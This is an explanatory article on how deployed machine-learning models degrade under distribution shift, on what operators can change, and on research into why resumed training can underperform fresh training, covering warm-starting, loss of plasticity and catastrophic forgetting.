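# Changing a learning system when its environment changes: who decides, and when resumed training fails

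## What people can change when a deployed model stops fitting its environment

A machine-learning model is a mathematical function with adjustable numbers called weights. During training, an algorithm runs past examples through the function and adjusts the weights to bring its outputs closer to the known answers. People then deploy the model, which means they use it on new cases, for example to estimate a hospital patient's risk of dying, forecast tomorrow's electricity demand or time a city's traffic lights. After deployment, the weights of most models stay the same until somebody changes them, but patients, customers and traffic keep changing, so predictions that were good at launch get worse.

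The operator of a deployed system is the person or body that runs it and can change, restrict or stop it. When the model stops fitting its environment, the operator's most natural response is to keep training it on newer data, which is often enough. Sometimes no amount of further training helps, because the problem lies in something that training does not adjust. The outcome then depends on whether anyone notices this and has the authority to change what training leaves fixed.

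### How the data can shift

Distribution shift is a difference between a system's training data and the data it receives in use. A shift can change P(X), the probability of each kind of input X, or P(Y|X), the probability of each value of the predicted outcome Y given the input.

When P(X) changes and P(Y|X) stays the same, statisticians call the change covariate shift ("covariate" means an input). *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) gives the example of a vision model trained on daytime images and then used at night. The brightness and contrast of the night images differ from those of nearly all the training images, but the correct label for a cyclist is the same.

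A change in P(Y|X) is usually called concept shift or concept drift. In *Learning in the Presence of Concept Drift and Hidden Contexts*, an early treatment of the problem, Widmer and Kubat give the example of weather prediction rules, which can differ radically between seasons. The same wind and air pressure might come before rain in one season and before a dry day in another.

The same system can undergo both covariate shift and concept shift. *The Distribution Shift Problem in Transportation Networks using Reinforcement Learning and AI* (2025) describes a neural network that controls traffic signals using the number of vehicles in each lane. Covariate shift occurs if traffic grows and the counts move away from those in the training data. If the counts look the same as before but are now followed by different traffic at the junction over the next few minutes, that is concept shift, and someone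 who monitors only the counts will miss it. *A Six-Dimensional Taxonomy of Post-Training Adaptation Techniques with Applications in AI Governance* (Afdideh, Seoane and Abtahi, 2026) also notes that operators can often detect covariate shift without knowing any outcomes, whereas repairing a model after concept drift usually takes new labelled data (inputs paired with the true outcome), which cost money.

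Changes in P(X), P(Y) and P(Y|X) can share a cause. In *When Shift Happens*, Reddy, Rubio-Madrigal and colleagues (2025) consider an unrecorded variable U that influences both the inputs X and the outcome Y. A change in the distribution of U can shift all three at once. P(X), for example, is the average of P(X|U) over all values of U, weighted by how often each value occurs. The joint distribution of X and Y at each value of U stays constant, but nobody can observe it because U was not recorded. In their demonstration, Y rises with X within every environment, yet a linear regression on the pooled data learns that Y falls as X rises.

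Widmer and Kubat called such a variable a hidden context. Their industrial example is a program that shifted work between computers in a cluster. Whether a machine counted as overloaded depended on the mix of disk, processor and memory demands, but the program received only queue lengths. How often hidden variables cause such problems seems to depend on the type of data. According to *LLM Embeddings Improve Test-time Adaptation to Tabular Y|X-Shifts* (2024), the relation between inputs and outcome often changes in tabular data, such as census or hospital records, because variables are missing. In computer vision, where people label pictures consistently, most changes are in the inputs.

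### What training adjusts, and what people fix

Training adjusts a model's weights, while people set its configuration, which is everything around the weights: the inputs, the architecture (the model's components, their sizes and how they connect), the objective (the quantity that training is meant to reduce or increase), the choice of training data and the scope of use. Reconfiguration is any change people make to these. *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems*, by Sculley, Holt and fellow engineers at Google, lists configuration and changes in the external world among the sources of maintenance work in machine learning systems. The configurable options it lists include the features a system uses, how it selects data, its learning settings and the processing before and after the model.

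People can reconfigure a model without changing its weights. Afdideh and colleagues sort 48 techniques for adapting an existing model, and several work this way. An engineer can, for example, connect a language model to a searchable store of documents or rewrite its standing instructions to get different outputs from the same network.

An operator whose model has begun to fail has roughly eight options, which the table orders by how much they change the system. The times are rough estimates for a mid-sized system; for a very large model, training alone can take months.

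| Response | What changes | Data | Time | Authority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | Nothing | Recent outcomes, to check that the errors are tolerable | None | Operator, who accepts the errors |
| Recalibrate | Output scores or probabilities | A modest number of recent labelled cases | Hours to days | Engineers, within limits the operator has set |
| Resume training | Weights, starting from their last values | New labelled cases, usually mixed with old ones | Hours to weeks | Engineers, plus whoever approves releases |
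| Train from scratch | All weights, starting from random values | The full old and new data | As long as the original training | The same people, plus whoever pays |
| Add inputs | Inputs, then weights | Records of the new input next to outcomes | Weeks to months, mostly for collection | Operator, plus whoever controls the new data |
| Change architecture or objective | Design or goal, then weights | The full data; for a new goal, often new labels | Months | Designers, plus whoever answers for the goal |
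| Restrict use | Scope of use | Evidence of where the model fails | Minutes to days | Operator |
| Withdraw | The whole system leaves service | Evidence of harm, or a serious suspicion of it | Minutes, if a fallback exists | Operator, or a body above it |

An operator can make the largest changes, restricting or withdrawing a model, in an afternoon and with little evidence, provided that someone has the authority and there is another way to do the work. Rollback, which replaces the model in use with an earlier version, doesn't fit into this ordering by size. It requires a checkpoint, a saved copy of earlier weights, and it fixes a bad update. When the environment has changed, however, the earlier version usually fits no better than the current one.

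Even the decision to leave a model unchanged requires measuring its performance. *Transparent reporting of multivariable prediction models developed or validated using clustered data*, the medical reporting guideline known as TRIPOD-Cluster, repeats an older rule that researchers should measure how well a model performs on new data before updating it on that data.

Recalibration corrects a model's outputs without refitting it, for instance by lowering every predicted risk. Schnellinger, Yang and Kimmel (2021), in *Comparison of dynamic updating strategies for clinical prediction models*, show that recalibration can be effective and that larger updates can perform badly when data are scarce. They fitted a model of one-year mortality to Americans who received lung transplants in 2007–2009, then replayed 2010–2015 quarter by quarter under several update policies. Mortality fell from 17.8% to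 13.2% between the two periods, so the old model tended to overstate the risk. They compared the policies mainly by Brier score, the mean squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome (1 for death, 0 for survival), where lower is better.

Never updating the model gave a Brier score of 0.118, and quarterly recalibration, which re-estimates one or two numbers, gave 0.113. Refitting all 15 coefficients on only the latest quarter, with about 456 patients and 60 deaths, gave 0.118, statistically no better than never updating. When Schnellinger and colleagues added seven older quarters to each refit, the score was 0.113. None of the policies made the model much better at ranking patients by risk. The probability that it ranked a randomly chosen patient who died above one who survived was 0.603 without updates and at most 0.608 with them, where random ranking would give 0.5.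 Either the eight predictors carry too little information or death within a year of a transplant is that hard to predict, and re-estimating coefficients cannot show which.

Recalibration is not enough when the relationships between individual predictors and the outcome have changed. *Learning from drops*, a review of cancer diagnostics, recommends recalibration when the model still ranks patients well and only the level or spread of the predicted risks is off. When the relationships have changed, it recommends re-estimating some or all of them, and adding predictors where relevant new information exists. This advice is consistent with a simulation in *Dynamic updating of clinical survival prediction models in a changing environment*, in which a new treatment spread through a population by age group. In one version, the policies that refitted the model gave the best calibration slope, a measure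 of whether predicted risks are spread too widely or too narrowly. In practice, the developers of QRISK, a British cardiovascular risk score, update it yearly and also added predictors when QRISK2 became QRISK3, according to *Continual updating and monitoring of clinical prediction models*.

People can update a deployed model by resuming its training or by starting afresh. *Beyond Static Models* (2026), a survey of language models, treats continued training as the more practical way to refresh a model's knowledge when computing power is limited. It also lists the precautions, above all rehearsal, which means mixing old examples into the new data so that the model does not lose what it had learned. Firms that cannot accept any loss of accuracy often retrain from random weights instead.

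Changing the training data is sometimes enough to correct for a covariate shift. In *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift*, Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky (2023) trained models to predict from census records whether a person has a job. One training set contained too many people aged 25 or under. Giving the older people in it more weight raised accuracy on the general population from 69% to 80%, with no new data. Another training set contained nobody over 25, so there were no older people to reweight, and raising accuracy from 66% to 73% required new records from people of all ages.

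### An input that nobody recorded

Suppose that a kiosk at a railway station sells two coffees for every train that stops. With x trains, sales are y = 2x, and a model that has learned this from past days makes no errors. Then a rival cart starts to appear on a random half of days and takes ten sales whenever it does. Let z be 1 on days with the cart and 0 on the others, independent of x. Now

y = 2x − 10z,

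and the model has x as its only input.

The prediction with the lowest mean squared error is the average of y at each x. Since z averages 1/2, that average is 2x − 5. Actual sales then differ from the prediction by 5 − 10z, which is +5 without the cart and −5 with it, so the squared error is 25 every day.

| Prediction | Error without the cart | Error with the cart | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
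| 2x (the old model) | 0 | 10 | 50 |
| 2x − 5 (the best from x alone) | 5 | 5 | 25 |
| 2x − 10z (with z as an input) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Resumed training halves the error to 25 and then stops helping. More days of data, a larger network or a fresh start can't lower it further, because the same x now goes with two different values of y. *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts* (2026) allows for this in its definitions. It treats the outcome at each x as a draw from a probability distribution, which leaves room for hidden variables, whereas older theory often assumed a single correct value. Recalibration works as well here as any amount of training, since all that can be learned from x is to subtract 5 from every forecast.

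Adding z removes the error, but someone has to record each day whether the cart is there, and has to know this before the forecast is due. The old records cannot be used to estimate the cart's effect because z was 0 in all of them, so the model needs data from days with and without the cart. The old weights remain useful. An engineer can keep the slope of 2, give the new input a weight of zero and resume training, which will move that weight to −10. Reconfiguration and resumed training are often combined in this way.

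A proxy for z can also help, though less than z itself. For example, if a weather forecast correctly predicted 90% of the days with the cart and 90% of the days without it, the best achievable error would be 100 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 9. Reddy and colleagues argue for such proxies on theoretical grounds and find in their experiments that informative extra inputs improve predictions in new environments, even when those inputs do not cause the outcome.

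Repeated retraining on recent data can work even with z missing from the inputs if the cart comes for months and then stays away for months, because the last few days' sales show whether the cart is currently coming. It cannot work if the cart comes and goes at random from day to day. Widmer and Kubat built their learning programs for environments with long spells like the first. The programs learn only from a window of recent examples and shrink the window when accuracy falls sharply. One version also stores old rules in case an earlier context returns.

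Cai and colleagues constructed a real-data counterpart. They trained an employment model on census records from West Virginia, left out education, and applied the model to Maryland, where people tend to have more schooling. Accuracy was 70% in West Virginia and 61% in Maryland. To find out why, they split the rise in error into parts. Let P be the old environment and Q the new one, let R_P(x) and R_Q(x) be the expected error at input x in each, and let S be a distribution of inputs that are common in both. Then

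E_Q[R_Q] − E_P[R_P] = (E_S[R_P] − E_P[R_P]) + E_S[R_Q − R_P] + (E_Q[R_Q] − E_S[R_Q]).

The outer terms capture changes in the inputs, where hard but familiar cases become more frequent or cases appear that were rare or absent in training. The middle term compares the two environments on the same inputs, so it isolates the change in the relation between inputs and outcomes. This term was large in the Maryland case, which is a reason to look for a missing variable. A new model that included education reached 70% in Maryland, although it was trained only on West Virginia records. The test was easy because the experimenters had removed education themselves and knew it was missing. In general, the decomposition can indicate that something is missing, but a person who knows the subject still has to guess what it is.

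### Why resumed training can fail

The reasons fall into four groups: the starting weights, missing inputs or an unsuitable architecture, misleading or scarce data, and the wrong objective. This working classification is not an established one, and a failure can belong to more than one group.

Starting weights matter when the old solution interferes with learning the new one. A neural network that has been trained for a long time can lose plasticity, the ability to keep learning from new data, and end up performing worse than a new network trained on the same examples. Simple models don't have this problem. A logistic regression such as the transplant model has a single best set of coefficients for any ordinary data set, and a training algorithm that runs to completion finds it from any starting point.

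An unsuitable architecture makes the error level off above zero, as the missing input did in the kiosk example, even though the necessary information is available. A straight line fitted to a curve is wrong at most points whatever its slope, and a network that takes in one hour of readings cannot learn a weekly pattern.

There may be too little data for retraining, as in the transplant model's quarterly refits, or the data may be misleading. Labels may arrive late or contain errors. The model may also affect the records made after deployment, as when doctors treat the patients it flags and so prevent the outcomes it predicted. This is a feedback loop, in which a model's outputs change the data that people later use to judge or retrain it. If engineers resume training on new cases only, the network may lose accuracy on the old ones, a problem known as catastrophic forgetting.

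A wrong objective is the hardest problem to notice because training still improves the measure it optimizes. In the kiosk example, the old forecast, 2x, is exactly right on half of all days. The retrained forecast, 2x − 5, has a lower mean squared error but is never exactly right. An owner who cares only about how often the order matches sales exactly should prefer the old model, and more training on squared error would move the forecast further from what that owner needs. To fix this, people have to decide what counts as a good forecast, which they can't learn from sales data, however much they collect.

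### Training a fresh model as a test

To check whether the problem is in the starting weights or in one of the other three groups, engineers train a second model from random weights on the same data, with the same inputs, architecture and objective. They then compare it with the resumed model on recent cases that neither has trained on. If the fresh model does clearly better, the old weights (or settings carried over with them, such as a learning rate that has shrunk to almost zero) are holding the resumed model back. If both stall at the same unsatisfactory level, as they do at 25 at the kiosk, the cause is something else.

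In *Same accuracy, twice as fast*, Verwimp, Hacohen and Tuytelaars (2025) compared an image classifier trained from scratch with one whose training was simply resumed. They gave both models the same architecture and all of the old and new data, and found that the resumed model trained more slowly and was less accurate. They repeated every experiment five times, which matters because two fresh models that differ only in their random starting weights will also differ somewhat in accuracy.

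In practice, the condition people most often break is that both models train on the same data. *Building High-Quality Datasets for Portuguese LLMs* (2025) describes a language model trained from scratch on 120 billion tokens (word fragments) of Portuguese, which scored 11.7 on the paper's benchmark measure. A model with the same architecture scored 27.1 with half as many Portuguese tokens, but it started from the weights of TinyLlama, which was trained mainly on English. The old weights were a large advantage for the developers' purposes. As a diagnosis, though, the comparison is uneven, because those weights had already been trained on a huge English corpus that the fresh model never received. An operator who no longer has the original training data faces the same difficulty, since a fresh model may do worse only because it had less data to learn from.

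Because the test compares two models by score, it can also miss misleading labels or a score that measures the wrong thing. If both models score equally well, the data or the objective may still be at fault, and someone has to check the score against what the system is for. If both score equally badly, engineers can use the classification to decide whether to add a candidate input, try a more flexible architecture, or collect more and cleaner cases, changing one thing at a time. For the largest models, even one fresh run may cost too much, so engineers have to use smaller copies.

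### Three jobs for people

Discussions of human control over such systems tend to conflate three jobs: approving or rejecting single outputs, changing the system, and authorising the change. At the kiosk, the assistant who sees the cart and crosses out the morning's forecast is rejecting a single output. Her correction fixes that day's order but leaves the model as wrong as before. The analyst changes the system by adding a column for the cart and retraining the model. The owner authorises the change by agreeing to pay for the daily record and to rely on the new forecast. In a small business one person may do all three jobs, while in a hospital they are likely to be split among a nurse, a data team and a committee that rarely meet one another.

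Afdideh and colleagues leave human review of outputs out of their taxonomy because it does not modify the model, though they note that regulators may still care about it. They add that whether using a technique needs a new approval depends on the system's purpose and risk and on the applicable law, so the technique's name alone is not enough to decide.

Someone who reviews individual outputs is often the first to know that something has shifted, because she sees the cases the model gets wrong. If her corrections don't reach someone who can change the system, she has to keep making them every day. Being able to change the system is also of little use without permission. Schnellinger and colleagues could update their mortality model 24 times in six years of records. The official Lung Allocation Score uses predicted survival after transplant to help decide who receives a donor lung. By their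 account, it had changed twice since its adoption in May 2005, in 2010 and in 2015.

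## Experiments in which resumed training does worse than starting again

When new data arrive every day, most of the data are the same as the day before, so one reason to continue from yesterday's weights is to save computing time. *On Warm-Starting Neural Network Training* (Ash and Adams, 2019) compares networks resumed in this way with networks trained from scratch. The resumed networks took less time to train but were less accurate on images they had not seen, even though the environment had not changed.

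### Half the data, then all of it

For their main experiment, Ash and Adams used CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes such as cats, ships and lorries. They set aside a third of the images for testing and split the rest at random into two halves. They trained one network on the first half until it stopped improving, then continued training it on both halves together. They trained a second network of the same design from random weights on both halves.

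The experiments used ResNet-18 (an image classifier with 18 layers), a simpler three-layer network, and logistic regression. They also used two training algorithms, stochastic gradient descent (SGD) and Adam. SGD adjusts the weights in small steps, each based on a few examples. Adam is a variant that sets the step size separately for each weight.

| Model and algorithm | Fresh start | Resumed training |
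|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, SGD | 56.2% | 51.7% |
| ResNet-18, Adam | 78.0% | 74.4% |
| Three-layer network, SGD | 39.0% | 37.4% |
| Three-layer network, Adam | 39.4% | 36.1% |
| Logistic regression, SGD | 40.5% | 39.6% |
| Logistic regression, Adam | 33.8% | 33.3% |

The ResNet lost 4.5 percentage points of accuracy with SGD and 3.6 with Adam. Repeated runs varied by only about one point, so these losses are unlikely to be due to chance. Logistic regression, which has a single best solution, lost less than a point, which Ash and Adams do not consider significant. The loss also depended on the images. With Adam, the ResNet's accuracy fell from 41.4% to 35.0% on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, but only from 93.6% to 93.5% on photographs of house numbers, an easier task.

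Both halves of the data came from the same distribution, so resumed training can fail even without a shift. The two networks differed only in their starting weights, so those must be the cause. The resumed and the fresh ResNet fitted their training images equally well, so the training error did not reveal the problem. An engineer would have discovered it only by training the fresh network too, which resuming was meant to make unnecessary.

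Ash and Adams saved checkpoints during the first round and found that just a few passes through the half dataset were enough to make resumed training do worse than starting again. When they supplied the images 1,000 at a time and resumed training after each batch, the gap widened as the data accumulated.

To check whether bad settings explained the result, Ash and Adams tried every combination of four batch sizes (how many images go into one adjustment of the weights) and three learning rates (how large the adjustments are), and let the settings differ between the two rounds. Some resumed networks matched the fresh ones. But these took about as long to train as a fresh network, even without counting the time spent on the first half, and their final weights bore little relation to the weights they had started from. Ash and Adams conclude that these networks had in effect forgotten the first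 round, so the good settings worked by undoing the warm start. Standard techniques against overfitting, such as a penalty on large weights, raised accuracy but did not close the gap, because fresh networks benefited from them too.

The evidence is limited mostly to small images, and Ash and Adams used neither data augmentation (adding flipped or cropped copies of the images) nor a schedule that lowers the learning rate over time. A ResNet trained with these methods usually scores above 90% on CIFAR-10, so both networks in the comparison were weak by normal standards. The result also doesn't carry over to cases where new data are scarce. When Ash and Adams trained a ResNet on one dataset and continued on a small part of another, the old weights often helped. As they used more of the second dataset, a fresh start frequently became better, but they could not predict how much data this would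 take.

### Shrinking the old weights

Ash and Adams traced the problem to an imbalance in the gradients. An example's gradient is the change in the weights that would most quickly reduce the error on it. After the first round, the network is nearly certain of the right answer on every old image, so those images hardly affect the weights. The new images have much larger gradients and cause most of the weight changes at the start of the second round. A fresh network has no such imbalance because all the images are equally new to it.

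Their remedy, which they named shrink and perturb, consists of one operation before each new round of training:

new weight = λ × old weight + small random noise.

An engineer multiplies every weight by the same number λ, between 0 and 1, adds a small random number drawn separately for each weight, and then trains as usual on all the data. With λ = 1 and no noise, this is ordinary resumed training, and with λ = 0 only the random numbers remain, which is a fresh start. Intermediate values of λ fall between these two options, which the previous section treated as separate.

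A small calculation with a three-layer, two-class network shows why shrinking the weights helps. The network outputs a score z and gives the correct class the probability 1/(1 + e^(−z)). Its units are ReLUs, which pass on positive values and output zero otherwise, and it has no constant terms, so multiplying every weight by λ multiplies the score by λ³. The size of the gradient at the output is 1 minus the probability of the correct class.

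| | Score | Probability of the correct class | Gradient at the output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old image, before shrinking | 5 | 0.993 | 0.007 |
| New image, before shrinking | −1 | 0.27 | 0.73 |
| Old image, λ = 0.6 | 1.08 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| New image, λ = 0.6 | −0.22 | 0.45 | 0.55 |

Before shrinking, the new image's gradient is over 100 times as large as the old image's, and afterwards it is about twice as large. Shrinking doesn't change the signs of the scores, so the network still classifies the old image correctly, but with less confidence. Ash and Adams prove that shrinking preserves the chosen class in any network of this simple kind. Real networks are more complicated, but Ash and Adams found that a ResNet's accuracy suffered only under extreme shrinking.

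In the experiment with batches of 1,000 images, λ = 0.6 gave the same accuracy as starting afresh each time, and training was much faster. Some smaller values gave higher accuracy than a fresh start but saved less time. Adding noise alone did not bring resumed training up to the accuracy of a fresh start. Someone still has to choose λ and the amount of noise, and later experiments by other researchers suggest that the results are sensitive to these choices.

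### Two thousand tasks in a row

Ash and Adams kept the old data and the old task in their main experiments. In *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning* (2024), Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues studied networks that learn one new task after another. They took 1,000 classes of 700 images each from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. The network learned to tell one pair of classes apart, such as cats and houses, then another pair, such as stop signs and school buses, and so on for 2,000 tasks or more.

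Each task had 1,200 training images and 200 test images, reduced to 32 by 32 pixels. The network had three convolutional layers, which detect local patterns in an image, followed by three ordinary layers. Dohare and colleagues trained it for 250 passes through each pair's training images, then tested it on the same pair. They reset the weights into the two output units at every change of task but kept all the others. They picked the pairs at random, so later tasks were no harder on average than earlier ones, and a fall in accuracy had to come from the network.

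Accuracy on early tasks reached 88%. A preprint of the same work, *Maintaining Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning* (2023), reports that accuracy fell from 89% on an early task to 77% on the 2,000th. That is about the level of a linear network, which has no hidden layers and can only add up weighted pixel values, so the deep network had lost nearly all the advantage of its depth. With a large learning rate, the network did best on the first two tasks and later fell below the linear network, while with smaller rates it improved for a while and then declined. Dohare and colleagues averaged 30 runs for each setting, and one member of the team reproduced the result independently.

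Dohare and colleagues also ran an experiment that is closer to practice than training a classifier on 2,000 unrelated pairs of objects. It resembles a product whose owner keeps adding categories. They trained an 18-layer residual network on five classes of CIFAR-100, then on ten, and so on up to 100, always with all the data for the classes so far. At every stage they compared it with a network trained from random weights on the same classes. They used data augmentation and a learning-rate schedule, which Ash and Adams had left out.

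The resumed network was more accurate than the fresh one up to about 40 classes. It then fell behind, and with all 100 classes its accuracy was 5% lower, a loss that Dohare and colleagues compare to removing a notable technical advance from the network. Resuming would have looked better in a test after the fourth or fifth update but worse by the twentieth, so an operator who has once found that resuming works cannot rely on that result indefinitely.

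Ash and Adams's networks could still fit their training data and did worse only on unseen images, whereas Dohare and colleagues describe their result as mostly a loss of the ability to fit new tasks at all. They leave open whether the same mechanism explains both failures.

### What changes inside the network

Only the weights differ between the first task and the 2,000th, so something about the original small random weights must have made learning easy. To find out what, Dohare and colleagues used a problem that needed less computation. They took 60,000 images of handwritten digits, scrambled the pixels in the same way in every image, and trained the network to recognize the digits in one pass. They repeated this for up to 800 tasks, scrambling the pixels in a new way for each. Accuracy rose over the first tasks and then fell steadily, while three things changed in the network.

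Some units became inactive. If a ReLU unit outputs zero for every example, its gradient is also zero, so training no longer changes the weights leading into it. With one learning rate, up to a quarter of all units had become inactive after 800 tasks. The weights also grew. Large weights can make the error change steeply in some directions and hardly at all in others, which slows gradient descent. Finally, the units became more alike. Dohare and colleagues measured this by the effective rank of a layer, roughly the number of independent signals it carries. When many units carry the same signal, the network has fewer distinct signals to use in learning the next task.

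These changes are plausible causes, but the evidence for them is mostly correlational. Dropout, which switches off random units during training, made the loss of plasticity worse without worsening any of the three measures. *Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?* (Hernandez-Garcia, Figliolia and Millidge, 2026) found no measure that consistently tracked the decline. One model, with 12 million parameters, kept getting worse after its share of inactive units had stopped rising. In another, with 106 million, the average weight shrank for a time while learning got worse.

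The decline in the digit experiment may depend on how it was measured. Dohare and colleagues averaged accuracy over each whole task, including the first few answers after every change. *Directions of Curvature as an Explanation for Loss of Plasticity* (2023) shows that such an average can get worse even when the network ends every task with the same error, because it starts each one from a worse position. This objection doesn't apply to the ImageNet result, since the network was tested after training on each pair.

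Adam, the algorithm that gave Ash and Adams their most accurate ResNets, did badly in the digit experiment. About 60% of the units died early on, and the loss of plasticity was severe. A technique that does well when a network trains once may be a poor choice for a network that has to keep learning, and this may not be apparent after the first few updates.

### Replacing the least useful units

Dohare and colleagues propose a remedy called continual backpropagation, which restarts a small part of the network at a time. Backpropagation is the standard way to calculate how each weight should change. The new algorithm also finds units that contribute little and gives them new random weights.

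For every hidden unit, it keeps a running score u of how much the unit contributes to the next layer:

u ← 0.99 × u + 0.01 × |output of the unit| × (sum of the absolute values of its outgoing weights).

A unit scores low if its output is usually close to zero or its outgoing weights are small. At intervals, the algorithm picks the lowest-scoring unit in a layer, draws new random values for its incoming weights and sets its outgoing weights to zero. The new unit therefore has no effect on the network's outputs until training changes its outgoing weights. It would also have the lowest score and be replaced again at once, so the algorithm does not replace new units until a fixed number of updates have passed.

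In the CIFAR-100 experiment, continual backpropagation removed the loss of plasticity even though it rarely replaced units. It replaced a fraction of 0.00001 of the eligible units per update, which is about one unit every 200 updates for a layer of 512 units. On the 5,000th ImageNet task, the network with continual backpropagation ended only slightly more accurate than a fresh one, but it reached its best accuracy after about ten passes through the data, while the fresh one needed about 125.

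Simpler methods can do nearly as well. An ordinary penalty on large weights kept the ImageNet network learning for at least 5,000 tasks, but only partly solved the digit problem. Shrink and perturb, applied in small amounts at every step, nearly solved both, although too much noise made the loss of plasticity worse and too little had no effect. *Maintaining Plasticity in Continual Learning via Regenerative Regularization* (2023) tests a penalty called L2 Init, which pulls the weights back towards their initial random values. On unseen images in three sequences of tasks, including the one from ImageNet, it did about as well as continual backpropagation.

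With any of these methods, engineers no longer have to decide after each update whether to start again. They set the replacement rate or the size of the penalty in advance, and the algorithm applies it from then on. They can still choose a bad value. Dohare and colleagues also trained a simulated four-legged robot to walk, and a penalty strong enough to prevent the decline kept the robot from finding better ways of walking.

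### Failing to learn and forgetting

Loss of plasticity is easy to confuse with catastrophic forgetting, the loss of old skills, but a network can have either problem without the other. In the CIFAR-100 experiment, Dohare and colleagues kept the old images in the training data, so the shortfall came mainly from poorer learning rather than forgetting. Continual backpropagation does nothing to prevent forgetting, because it measures a unit's usefulness only on the current data and may discard one that an earlier task needed.

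*Learning Dynamics of Continual Learning* (Ren, Deng and colleagues, 2026) describes the opposite case, in which a model learns well but forgets. The researchers continued training Qwen3-4B, a language model with about four billion parameters, on a large set of worked solutions to mathematics problems. Its score on a separate test of school mathematics rose from 85.2% to 89.2%. But when it was given multiple-choice questions and told to return only the letter A, B, C or D, it failed to follow the instruction 63.7% of the time, up from 11.4% before the extra training. In these failures, it often wrote out a solution in the style of the new data.

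The model still chose the correct answer almost as often, but it no longer answered briefly. When Ren and colleagues extracted the chosen letter from the long replies, accuracy had fallen only from 69.4% to 68.1%. A test that scored only correctness would have shown almost none of the change.

They distinguish two ways forgetting happens. In what they call collision, a few training examples contradict something the model is confident about, and each one changes the weights a lot. Leaving out the most extreme of these examples protected other abilities with little loss of the new skill. In erosion, many examples each shift the model slightly in the same direction, and filtering out extreme examples did little to prevent this. Changing the labels around the text helped more, so that training used "Problem" and "Result" where the deployed model would see "Question" and "Answer". With this change,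 Qwen3-4B disobeyed 31.5% of the time and scored 89.8% in mathematics. Qwen2.5-1.5B, a smaller model, still disobeyed 99.5% of the time, compared with 99.9% without the change.

The remedies for the two problems can conflict. Mixing in old examples protects old skills, while fresh random weights restore the ability to learn but erase everything the network knew. A fresh start solves both problems only if the operator still has all the old data, because the new network can then relearn the old skills.

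Sometimes a system both forgets what it learned and loses the ability to learn it again. This happened when Dohare and colleagues used a standard algorithm to train their simulated robot to walk, keeping the floor's friction constant. The robot improved for about three million training steps and then got worse, and by 20 million it failed in every attempt.

### When the change is gradual

Most tests of plasticity switch abruptly from one task to another, but few real environments change that way. Liu and Mou (2026), in *Do Neural Networks Lose Plasticity in a Gradually Changing World?*, argue that such tests exaggerate the loss of plasticity. When they added intermediate stages between the tasks in standard tests, networks lost much less plasticity.

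In one test, a network has to memorise random labels for images of handwritten digits, and each new task gives the same images new random labels. When the labels changed all at once, a four-layer network without countermeasures went from 100% accuracy on its training images to random guessing within 50 tasks. This is close to the worst case for resumed training, because nothing learned in one task helps with the next.

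To make the change gradual, Liu and Mou blended the labels. A number α rises from 0 to 1 in equal steps, and the network trains at every step. In the first half of the transition, the target is

(1 − 2α) × old label + 2α × uniform distribution,

where the uniform distribution gives every class the same probability. In the second half, the uniform part shrinks again and the new label takes its place. Suppose the old label of an image is 3 and there are ten classes. At α = 0.25, the target gives the 3 a probability of 0.55 and each other digit 0.05. At α = 0.5, every digit has a probability of 0.1. At α = 0.75, the new label has 0.55.

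Smaller steps preserved more plasticity. With an immediate change, accuracy fell sharply after 20 tasks. Two steps of 0.5 reduced the decline but did not prevent it. Steps of 0.02, or 50 stages between tasks, kept accuracy close to perfect, although Liu and Mou report a minor loss after task 35 in their main comparison on the same problem.

Slowness alone may not explain the improvement. Halfway through each transition, the labels train the network to consider every answer equally likely. This removes its confidence in the old answers, much as shrinking the weights does. Changes in the real world rarely pass through such a stage. Task sampling, another of Liu and Mou's methods, avoids this objection by training at each stage on a share 1 − α of examples from the old task and a share α from the new one. They tested it on a small text model that had to learn a series of ciphers. Without countermeasures,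 the model's score on unseen text had fallen to 20% after 50 abrupt changes of cipher, but it stayed high with task sampling.

Liu and Mou explain this geometrically. Training moves the weights downhill on a surface whose height is the error, until they reach the bottom of a valley. A sudden change of task replaces the surface, and the weights may end up in a valley where the error is still high. If the surface moves only slightly at each stage, the weights can stay in the same valley and follow it. Liu and Mou prove that this works under certain assumptions, including that the valley is shaped like a bowl and that each change slightly stretches or rotates the surface. It is not known how closely real networks meet these assumptions, so the experiments are stronger evidence than the proof.

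Other experiments show that plasticity can also decline when change is slow. Dohare and colleagues built a regression problem in which one bit of the input flips at long intervals and the rule that links inputs to outcomes never changes. The error still rose over three million examples, and with some types of unit it reached the level of a linear model. The network had only five hidden units and was trained to match one with 100, so it could never learn the whole rule and had to keep adjusting. In Ash and Adams's experiments, resumed training did worse than starting again even though the environment did not change.

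Gradual change therefore seems to reduce and delay the loss without always preventing it. Even when the world changes suddenly, operators can partly control the pace of change in training by phasing in new data, as task sampling does. OpenAI's engineers took a similar approach when they introduced changes to the game that their system OpenAI Five was learning. The drawback is that the model trains partly on outdated examples during the transition.

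### Larger models

The networks in most of these experiments are tiny by current standards, and a larger network might have enough spare capacity to avoid the problem. *Understanding plasticity in neural networks* (2023) reports an early test of this idea on image classifiers. Plasticity loss was most extreme in small networks, but it persisted in the largest network that fit in a single graphics processor's memory.

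For language models, the most systematic evidence so far comes from Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues. They trained eight models, with between 5 and 314 million parameters (excluding the vocabulary table), on English, Chinese, French, Japanese, Spanish, German, Portuguese and Russian in turn, using five billion tokens of each. They repeated this cycle up to 48 times with fresh text. After every cycle, they trained a copy of each model on five billion tokens of Vietnamese and recorded how quickly its error fell. They then discarded the copy, so that Vietnamese was always new to the model.

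At first, practice with other languages generally made Vietnamese easier to learn. The largest model improved by more than 1.5% on the measure of learning speed. Eventually every model got worse again, the two smallest right after the first cycle and the one with 83 million parameters after the seventh. The number of five-billion-token blocks T before the decline sets in roughly followed

T = 0.000013 × P^0.8269,

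where P is the number of parameters. Doubling the size of a model thus delays the decline by a factor of about 1.8. For a model with one billion parameters, the formula predicts a start after 360 blocks, or 1.8 trillion tokens, and for seven billion parameters, after about nine trillion.

Those predictions extend well beyond the largest model tested, and the formula fits some of the eight models poorly. The effect was small, and differences between the languages sometimes obscured it. The percentages compare each model with its own state after the first cycle, so they do not show that a fresh network would have learned Vietnamese better.

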